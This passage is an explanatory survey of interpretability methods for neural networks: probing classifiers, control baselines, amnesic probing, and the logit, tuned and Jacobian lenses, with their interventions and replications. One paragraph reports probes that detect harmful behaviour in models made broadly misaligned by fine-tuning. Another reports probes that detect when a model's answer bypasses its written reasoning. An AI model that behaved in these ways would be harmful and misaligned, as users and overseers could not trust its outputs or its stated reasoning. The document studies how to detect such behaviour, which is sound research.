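The two remedies seem to give different best layers for parts of speech, since layer 1 has the shorter code but layer 2 is more selective. They differ because selectivity subtracts the control score and code length doesn't. If one subtracts the code length for real tags from the code length for random ones, layer 2 also comes out ahead, by 602 to 419. Word identity is useful for predicting parts of speech, so whether to discount it depends on the research question. Code length suits a question about how easily one can extract the tags by any route, while selectivity is better for testing whether the layer represents tags separately from words.

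### Probes on untrained networks

A probe can also do well on an untrained network. In Alain and Bengio's small MNIST network, probe error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers before any training. Random nonlinear features were enough to make the digits easier to separate. Probe accuracy that rises with depth is therefore evidence of learning only if it exceeds the accuracy on an untrained copy of the network.

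Voita and Titov ran this comparison on seven language tasks by replacing all of ELMo's weights above the embedding layer with random matrices. The table gives accuracy and then code length, in thousands of bits, for three of the tasks.

| Task | Embedding | Random layer 1 | Trained layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3%, 462 | 95.7%, 294 | 97.8%, 192 |
| Grammatical relations | 80.9%, 175 | 90.3%, 106 | 94.0%, 74 |
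| Semantic roles | 81.1%, 381 | 84.4%, 365 | 91.9%, 212 |

The random layer improves on the embedding because it mixes in neighbouring words. It achieves 62% of the trained layer's reduction in code length for parts of speech but only 9% for semantic roles (who did what to whom), so this baseline is needed more for some tasks than for others. In the trained network, code lengths differed from one layer to the next, but they were the same at both random layers, so extra depth without training didn't help with these tasks.

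When contexts are short, a layer can have more units than there are distinct inputs. A linear probe can then usually give each input any label, so every property is readable even from a random layer. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, warn about this for a model with 768 units per layer and only 256 possible two-token prefixes.

### Perfectly readable, but a small part of the layer

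A linear probe can predict a property accurately even when that property accounts for little of a layer's activity. Cagnetta and Acevedo could measure both the accuracy and the share of activity because they knew every variable behind their data. They generated 32-token sentences from a tree in which one hidden symbol expands into two, each of those into two more, and so on for five levels. They trained a five-block transformer on these sentences to predict the next token.

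To find out what each state encodes, they fitted a least-squares map from all 63 symbols in the tree to the state. If $A_Z$ is the part of the map that belongs to symbol $Z$, with covariance $\Sigma_Z$, and $\Sigma_h$ is the covariance of the state, then the share of variance that the symbol accounts for is

$$S_Z = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(A_Z \Sigma_Z A_Z^\top)}{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_h}.$$

A linear probe works in the opposite direction, predicting the symbol from the state. After the third block, a probe could recover the symbol that governs the first eight tokens with an $R^2$ of about 1, even where that symbol accounted for about 10% or less of the variance. A symbol that accounts for little of the variance can still be recovered if it is encoded in its own directions.

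Probes can also overstate what a layer encodes. Symbols in the tree are correlated, so a probe for a parent symbol has an $R^2$ of 0.11 to 0.23 wherever the layer encodes its children. The joint regression avoids this by counting only what a symbol adds to all the others. If a state depends only on one token, the share for that token's parent is exactly zero, although a probe would still detect the parent.

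The shares of variance also change with depth. At the ninth token, the symbol for the first eight tokens accounted for 71% of the variance after the third block, 26% after the fourth and 4% after the fifth. Since a probe can be perfect at about 10%, its accuracy might hardly fall over the same blocks. These figures come from one small model and one artificial grammar, so the shares in a language model may be different. But for purely geometric reasons, a property in any network can be perfectly readable while accounting for little of the variance. This also explains why probes and similarity scores can disagree, since a perfectly readable property with 1% of the variance would barely affect linear CKA.

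### Information that the network doesn't use

A probe can recover a property that has no effect on the network's output. If a layer holds $(a, b)$ and every later layer ignores $b$, a probe can recover $b$ perfectly even though changing $b$ would not change the output.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests whether a model uses a property by removing that property from the representation and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. In one experiment, the researchers removed part-of-speech information from BERT's representations and passed the result to the layer that predicts words. They found that high probe accuracy did not mean the model used the information for its predictions.

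To remove a property linearly, one can subtract each state's component along the probe's weight vector:

$$h' = h - \frac{w^\top h}{w^\top w}\,w.$$

One then trains a new probe on the altered states and repeats the removal until no linear probe succeeds. This is necessary because the property may be readable from several places. If two units both hold it and the network uses only one, deleting the other would wrongly suggest that the network doesn't depend on the property. Removing the same number of random directions is a useful comparison, since any large deletion may damage the network.

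A change in behaviour after the deletion may not be due to the property alone, because the deleted directions may also carry other information. If behaviour doesn't change, the network may still use the property, which may survive in a nonlinear form that no linear probe can recover.

### Which depth probes best in current models?

In Alain and Bengio's networks, probes worked best on the last layers because they predicted the same classes the networks had learned to output. Language models learn to predict the next token, so there is no similar reason for other properties to be most readable in the last layers. In Cagnetta and Acevedo's transformer, the fifth block largely replaced the codes for hidden symbols with information about upcoming tokens. In some positions, the next token accounted for up to 31% of the variance.

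In recent work on large language models, probe performance often peaks in the middle layers, but the location of the peak depends on the property. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) trained probes on models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning. Probes for harmful behaviour had AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.95, which peaked around layers 32 to 48 and declined slightly at the end. Probes for the models' self-assessments had AUROCs above 0.9 that hardly changed from layer 8 onwards, so it makes little sense to ask which layer is best for that property.

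*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) probed all 42 layers of a language model to study whether its answers depend on its written reasoning. At layers 10 to 25, linear probes and nonlinear probes with a hidden layer were both about 80% accurate at predicting whether the model bypassed its reasoning. The nonlinear probe for whether an error in the reasoning carried through to the answer did best at layers 22 to 28, reaching 86.2%. On a three-way classification, the nonlinear probe was about 7 points better than the linear one across layers, so some of the information was not in linear form.

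Before probing, the researchers reduced the activations to the 128 directions with the most variance, which kept only 52.7% of the total variance at layer 22. A property may be perfectly readable even if it accounts for very little variance, so this step could have discarded useful information, and more at some layers than at others.

The exact best layer is often uncertain. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), probes that use attention to combine token states predicted the model's answers to multiple-choice science questions. For DeepSeek-R1, which has 61 layers, the best was layer 39, with 67.8% accuracy. For GPT-OSS, the best was layer 16 (50.74%) when the probes were trained on another dataset and used unchanged, and layer 19 (50.95%) after a little fine-tuning. With 198 questions, one answer changes accuracy by about half a percentage point, so this difference is no reason to prefer either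 layer. Choosing the best of many layers on the test set also slightly overstates that layer's accuracy.

In image transformers too, the benefit of probing an intermediate layer depends on the task. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) compared several families of models with 307 million parameters. On CIFAR-10, the best layer was only slightly better than the last. On Quickdraw, a dataset of simple drawings that these models found much harder to transfer to, intermediate layers were substantially better than the last in every family.

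## What is found when middle layers are decoded linearly into words?

A lens turns a middle layer's state into a ranked list of words, using the unembedding that the model normally applies to its final state. Unlike a probe, which tests for one property, a lens doesn't require the researcher to choose what to look for in advance. The list sometimes includes an intermediate step that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, such as "spider" when the question is how many legs a web-spinning animal has. How early in the network such words appear depends on the linear map that takes the state to the final layer.

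### Three maps to the final layer

The three best-known lenses all compute

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{norm}$ is the model's final normalisation. They differ only in the matrix $A_\ell$ and the constant $b_\ell$.

**The logit lens**, introduced in 2020 by a blogger writing as nostalgebraist, sets $A_\ell = I$ and $b_\ell = 0$, so it needs no fitting. It gives the words that the model would predict if every later block added nothing. It assumes that a concept has the same direction in a middle layer as at the output, which is reasonable near the end of a residual stream. But Belrose and colleagues showed in 2023 that its readouts favour certain tokens and are unreliable in early layers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports that they also found it fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

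**The tuned lens**, which Belrose and colleagues proposed as a remedy, trains an affine map for each layer to minimise

$$E\left[\sum_v p_{\text{final}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{final}}(v)}{p_\ell(v)}\right],$$

where $p_{\text{final}}$ is the model's own next-token distribution and $p_\ell$ is the lens's. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical. Training can start from the identity matrix, as in *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026). With 4,096 units, each layer's map has about 16.8 million weights, but gradient descent doesn't have to go through the model's blocks. The least-squares maps of Yom Din and colleagues match the final states instead, including directions that barely affect the predicted words.

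**The Jacobian lens** uses the averaged Jacobian, $A_\ell = \bar J_\ell$, and no constant. It ranks words by how strongly $h_\ell$ tends to promote them, now or later in the text. As Rohweder and colleagues point out, $\bar J_\ell h_\ell$ does not predict the final state, because it lacks the constant term of the Taylor approximation. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic usually leave out the last block, because including it sometimes made the word lists noisier.

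The Jacobian lens takes the most computation to fit. It needs one backward pass per unit and prompt, so 1,000 prompts and 4,096 units require about 4.1 million passes. For *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) fitted the lens at every layer of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, in about three hours on at most three B200 processors. Far fewer prompts may be enough, since Neel Nanda found that ten did almost as well as 1,000 in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which he wrote at Anthropic's invitation. *Welcome to the J-Space* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced ready-made lenses for 12 models, which researchers can use instead of fitting their own.

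### One prompt, layer by layer

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on a prompt that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could answer with "red" only after identifying the planet Mars. The table shows the top words, with depth as a percentage of the network.

| Depth | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | Noise | No meaningful words | Noise |
| About 38–58% | Fragments such as "vah" and "valea" | "red" | "color" |
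| Above 58% | "Mars", then "red" | "red" | "Mars", then "red" |
| Last few layers | "red" | "red" | "red" |

The logit and Jacobian lenses produced "Mars" in the same upper layers, but only the Jacobian lens produced a sensible word in earlier layers. The tuned lens ranked the final answer first from 38% of the depth onwards.

*J-Space* (2026), an article on the machine learning site Hugging Face, gives a similar example for an open model, Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and was the top word from layer 22 to 24. With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. The article doesn't test the tuned lens.

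These prompts illustrate how the lenses differ but can't establish how often they do. Gurnee and colleagues say they chose their examples to show the weaknesses of the other two lenses.

### Why a better prediction can hide the intermediate step

Gurnee and colleagues say the tuned lens "skips ahead" to the output. Nanda's explanation is that a fitted map captures whatever later layers tend to compute from a state, whereas a derivative measures the effect of a change too small to trigger that computation.

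Suppose a middle state has two units. The first, $a$, is 1 if the text concerns a spider and 0 otherwise. The second, $q$, is 1 if the text asks for a number of legs and 0 otherwise. At the final layer, the score of "spider" is $a$, and the score of "eight" is 4 if both units are 1 and 0 otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common, the best affine prediction of the score of "eight" is

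$$2a + 2q - 1.$$

For a question about a spider's legs, the fitted map gives "eight" a score of 3 and "spider" a score of 1, so "eight" comes first. If the score of "eight" jumps somewhere between the four natural states but is flat at each of them, like the plateaus researchers have found in GPT-2, its derivative is 0 at all of those states. The averaged Jacobian then gives "spider" a score of 1 and "eight" a score of 0, so "spider" comes first.

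The explanation depends on where the network's output changes steeply. If the score of "eight" rose sharply at the natural states, the averaged Jacobian could also rank "eight" first.

### Tests with known intermediates

For a systematic comparison, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts whose intermediate concepts they already knew. The sets covered two-step facts, associations, several languages, the order of arithmetic operations, rhymes and spelling mistakes. The researchers counted a concept as found if it was among the top $k$ words at any layer, then combined the results for many values of $k$ into one score.

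The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step facts and associations and substantial for the other four. The tuned lens came last overall and found almost nothing for associations and rhymes. In those two sets, the lens was applied at a full stop or a line break, where the next token gives little information about the concept.

Counting a success at any layer favours lenses whose top words change with depth, because each new word is another chance to find the concept. It also doesn't show at which layer the concept first appeared. Nanda notes that intermediates are probably still present in late layers, where the logit lens works well, so the scores may understate the Jacobian lens's advantage in earlier layers.

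He also points out that most of the advantage disappears when the Jacobian lens includes only effects on the current position. This suggests that the logit lens does worse mainly because it decodes the next word rather than later ones, and less because the layers use different coordinates. Evidence from open models is mixed, since Yan and colleagues found that same-position effects alone retained 91% of the concept count in Qwen3-8B.

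The ranking reverses when the test is how well a lens predicts the model's next token. The tuned lens is best at every depth, as expected from its training objective, and the Jacobian lens is worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. A lens's accuracy at predicting the output is therefore a poor indicator of whether it reveals the intermediate steps that lead to that output.

In the first third of the network, the tuned lens predicts better than the logit lens almost entirely because of the constant it adds. Gurnee and colleagues found that the two lenses' token directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, and that removing the constant made their readouts nearly identical. The constant is the same for every input, so it can improve the average prediction without decoding anything from the state.

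In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), tuned lenses decoded more accurate next-token probabilities from early to middle layers than the models gave as their final output. The paper tested Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 models on sequences from a hidden Markov model, for which the correct probabilities are known, and trained each lens only on its model's own outputs. It concludes that later layers move a good prediction slightly away from the truth. But some of the improvement could come from the fitting, because a lens trained on many outputs will average out a model's errors if its probabilities are too high as often as too low.

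### Swapping one concept for another

As with probes, finding a word in a readout doesn't show that the model uses the concept. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) therefore treats Jacobian lens readouts only as descriptions of a state. Testing whether the model uses the concept requires an intervention.

Gurnee and colleagues give each token a lens vector, $v = \bar J_\ell^\top u$, where $u$ is the token's row in the unembedding matrix. To replace concept $s$ with concept $t$, they put the two vectors side by side in a matrix $V = [v_s\ v_t]$ and compute

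$$c = V^+ h, \qquad h' = h + V(\tilde c - c),$$

where $V^+$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$ and $\tilde c$ contains the two entries of $c$ in reverse order. The entries of $c$ are the amounts of the two vectors that best reproduce $h$.

For example, let $v_s = (1, 0, 0)$, $v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $h = (4.6, 0.8, 10)$. Here $c = (4, 1)$, because $4v_s + v_t = (4.6, 0.8, 0)$. Swapping the amounts gives $v_s + 4v_t = (3.4, 3.2, 0)$, so $h' = (3.4, 3.2, 10)$. The large third entry stays the same, and the squared length of the change is only about 6% of the squared length of $h$.

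In the spider example, replacing "spider" with "ant" changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 two-step questions with randomly chosen replacements, the answer changed as intended in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate, such as "spider", took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the depth. This makes it less likely that the answer changed because the vector for "spider" already contains some of the vector for "8".

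The same swap can also affect different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" led Claude to give China's capital, language and continent. But across 16 kinds of question, the swap produced the intended answer in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present in the readout.

On two-step questions, removing a logit or tuned lens vector changed Claude's output about half as much as removing the corresponding Jacobian lens vector. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes slightly too far in describing the logit and tuned lenses as largely unsuitable for interventions.

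### A small share of the variance

Gurnee and colleagues then tested how much of a concept's effect lies along the lens vectors. They recorded Sonnet 4.5's states after prompts such as "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts to get a concept vector. They split this vector into a lens component and a remainder. The lens component, the best combination they found of 16 lens vectors with no negative weights, accounted for a median of only 6 to 7% of the concept vector's variance.

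Researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the item for another from the same category that was not among the model's ten most likely answers. The table shows how often the new item reached the top five answers.

| What they swapped | New item in the top five |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% |
| Lens component of the concept vectors | 59% |
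| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |

Holding the relevant lens coordinates at their original values in all layers reduced the 5% to zero, so the remainder's small effect passed through lens directions.

Explained variance is therefore a poor guide to what a linear fit preserves, and the low-variance directions in GPT-2 were earlier evidence of this. If a report depends on directions with 7% of the variance, a map that reproduces everything else has an $R^2$ of 0.93 but loses the information the report depends on.

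However, the 59% and 5% measure each part's effect per unit of length, not its natural contribution, because the researchers rescaled every change to the same size. A component with 6.5% of the variance normally has about a quarter of the remainder's length, so rescaling increased its relative size almost fourfold.

The test also favours lens vectors because they are defined by their effect on output words. A second experiment partly avoids this problem by changing an unspoken intermediate result instead of the reported word. Across 90 two-step questions, swapping the lens component changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, about the same as swapping the lens vectors themselves (60%). This component used up to 25 lens vectors and typically accounted for 10 to 15% of the variance. Swapping the remainder worked in 28% of trials, but in only 6% when the lens coordinates were held fixed.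 The remainder therefore contributes to these answers mostly by changing lens directions in later layers.

The lens directions matter much less for other tasks, so a direction's importance depends on the task as well as on its variance. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one, only at the tokens of a question about a Spanish passage. When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, Claude then answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Removing the ten strongest lens directions at each position, over a wide range of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but hardly affected accuracy on multiple-choice questions or sentiment classification.

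### Replications on open models

Outside researchers can't repeat the experiments on Claude because its weights aren't public. Nanda and two collaborators tried many of them on Qwen3.6-27B. They used new test questions and a Jacobian lens fitted to 25 prompts.

| Test | Result in Qwen |
|---|---|
| Several languages | Replicated for both readouts and swaps |
| Spelling mistakes | Replicated |
| Associations | Low scores, but related words ranked highly |
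| Two-step facts | Swapping the intermediate worked, but swapping the answer always worked better |
| Rhymes and arithmetic | Failed |
| Naming a chosen item | Weak but positive effect of swaps |

Nanda considers the main claims replicated. The results for two-step facts are a weak point because, if the vectors for France and Paris are similar, swapping France may work only by partly swapping Paris. The Claude experiment seemed to rule out this explanation. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy, and says the failures on rhymes and arithmetic may be due to experimental error or a less capable model.

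*J-Lens a Failed Replication on GPT-2*, by a self-described beginner, reports that the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The main test was predicting the model's next token, and Gurnee and colleagues had also found the Jacobian lens worse at this. In the replication, the Jacobian lens also did worse on the next five tokens, which is harder to reconcile with its purpose. But the experiment didn't test intermediate concepts, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2.

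The GPT-2 experiment also shows how ranking tests can mislead. With all but the largest 1% of the averaged Jacobian's entries set to zero, the lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But it produced only nine different top tokens across 60 prompts, all generic, such as commas and spaces. Common tokens are often correct, so a lens can score well by ranking them highly for every input.

Several findings still come only from Anthropic's tests of its own models:

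- the lead of the Jacobian lens over both other lenses on all six sets of prompts,
- the tuned lens's tendency to skip ahead,
- the 88%, 59% and 5% success rates,
- the 6 to 7% share of variance.

The evidence from open models supports the weaker claim that a Jacobian lens can reveal intermediate steps absent from the model's output, and that swapping the lens's vectors sometimes changes the answer to match.

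### When a concept does not survive the map

In September 2026, Wang and Reid tested the Jacobian lens on looped transformers, which run the same blocks several times. Ouro-2.6B runs 48 layers four times. Huginn-0125 repeats a core of four layers, and in this study it did so 16 times. Wang and Reid treated each repetition as a separate layer and fitted lenses to 1,000 Wikipedia texts. They used Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer, for comparison.

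One experiment followed the concept "Italy" in the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". For each map, it first checked that the source and target states both represented Italy, then tested whether the concept could still be recovered from the mapped state. The cosine similarity in the table indicates how well the map transfers the state as a whole.

| Map | Layers spanned | Cosine similarity | Italy recoverable? |
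|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, middle layer to target layer | 39 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Ouro, middle to end of the same loop | 11–23 | 0.3–0.5 | Yes |
| Ouro, loop 2 to loop 3 | 32–60 | 0.31–0.45 | No |

The map between Ouro's loops had a higher similarity than Qwen's but did not preserve the concept. Over the same 39 layers in Qwen, the lens's top word matched the model's next token only 2% of the time. Wang and Reid conclude that overall measures of fit can't establish whether a lens is usable over long distances. The table covers only one concept, but its results agree with the experiments on Claude. A few directions can have consistent effects across prompts and remain after averaging even when most of the state is lost.

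Wang and Reid attribute Ouro's result to its training, which requires the unembedding to work at the end of every loop. Each loop therefore converts its state into a form close to output tokens, and the next loop converts it back nonlinearly. A single matrix can't carry the concept across both conversions. Swaps and deletions in Ouro had to continue through all remaining loops, because each loop tended to reconstruct the original content. In Huginn, a linear map could carry concepts across about two repetitions, and interventions worked only within that range.

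A lens aimed at Ouro's final state produced punctuation throughout the first three loops. Lenses aimed at the end of each loop revealed meaningful concepts from the second loop onwards, so the first lens had failed to decode information that was present.

### Early layers and missing words

The same ambiguity affects ordinary transformers. In Claude, Jacobian lens readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the network. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that those layers may contain no concepts that can be put into words, or that the lens may fail to decode them. The lens vectors for early layers lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, so they distinguish words less well than later ones.

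Building the map differently may help. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes the R-lens, a variant that changes how derivatives pass through some operations, for example by treating the divisor in normalisation as constant. This can change which directions stand out, especially in early layers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* groups each layer's states into eight clusters, averages the Jacobians within each cluster, and combines the eight matrices with fitted weights. This preserves some differences between contexts that a single average would cancel.

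All three lenses can return only tokens from the model's vocabulary. A model that splits numbers into digits may represent twenty-two as one concept, but no single token stands for it. The vocabulary also contains word fragments and several spellings of the same word, so the number of active lens vectors isn't a count of concepts.

A lens limited to single tokens can express more in Qwen, because some of Qwen's Chinese tokens stand for whole phrases. Nanda and his collaborators found tokens meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence" in readouts for ambiguous text, such as puns and crossword clues. Pushing the states away from these tokens' lens vectors made Qwen less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. These results are preliminary, and the researchers hand-picked the prompts. Nanda suspects that English-language models have similar representations, but a lens limited to single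 English tokens would have no token for them.
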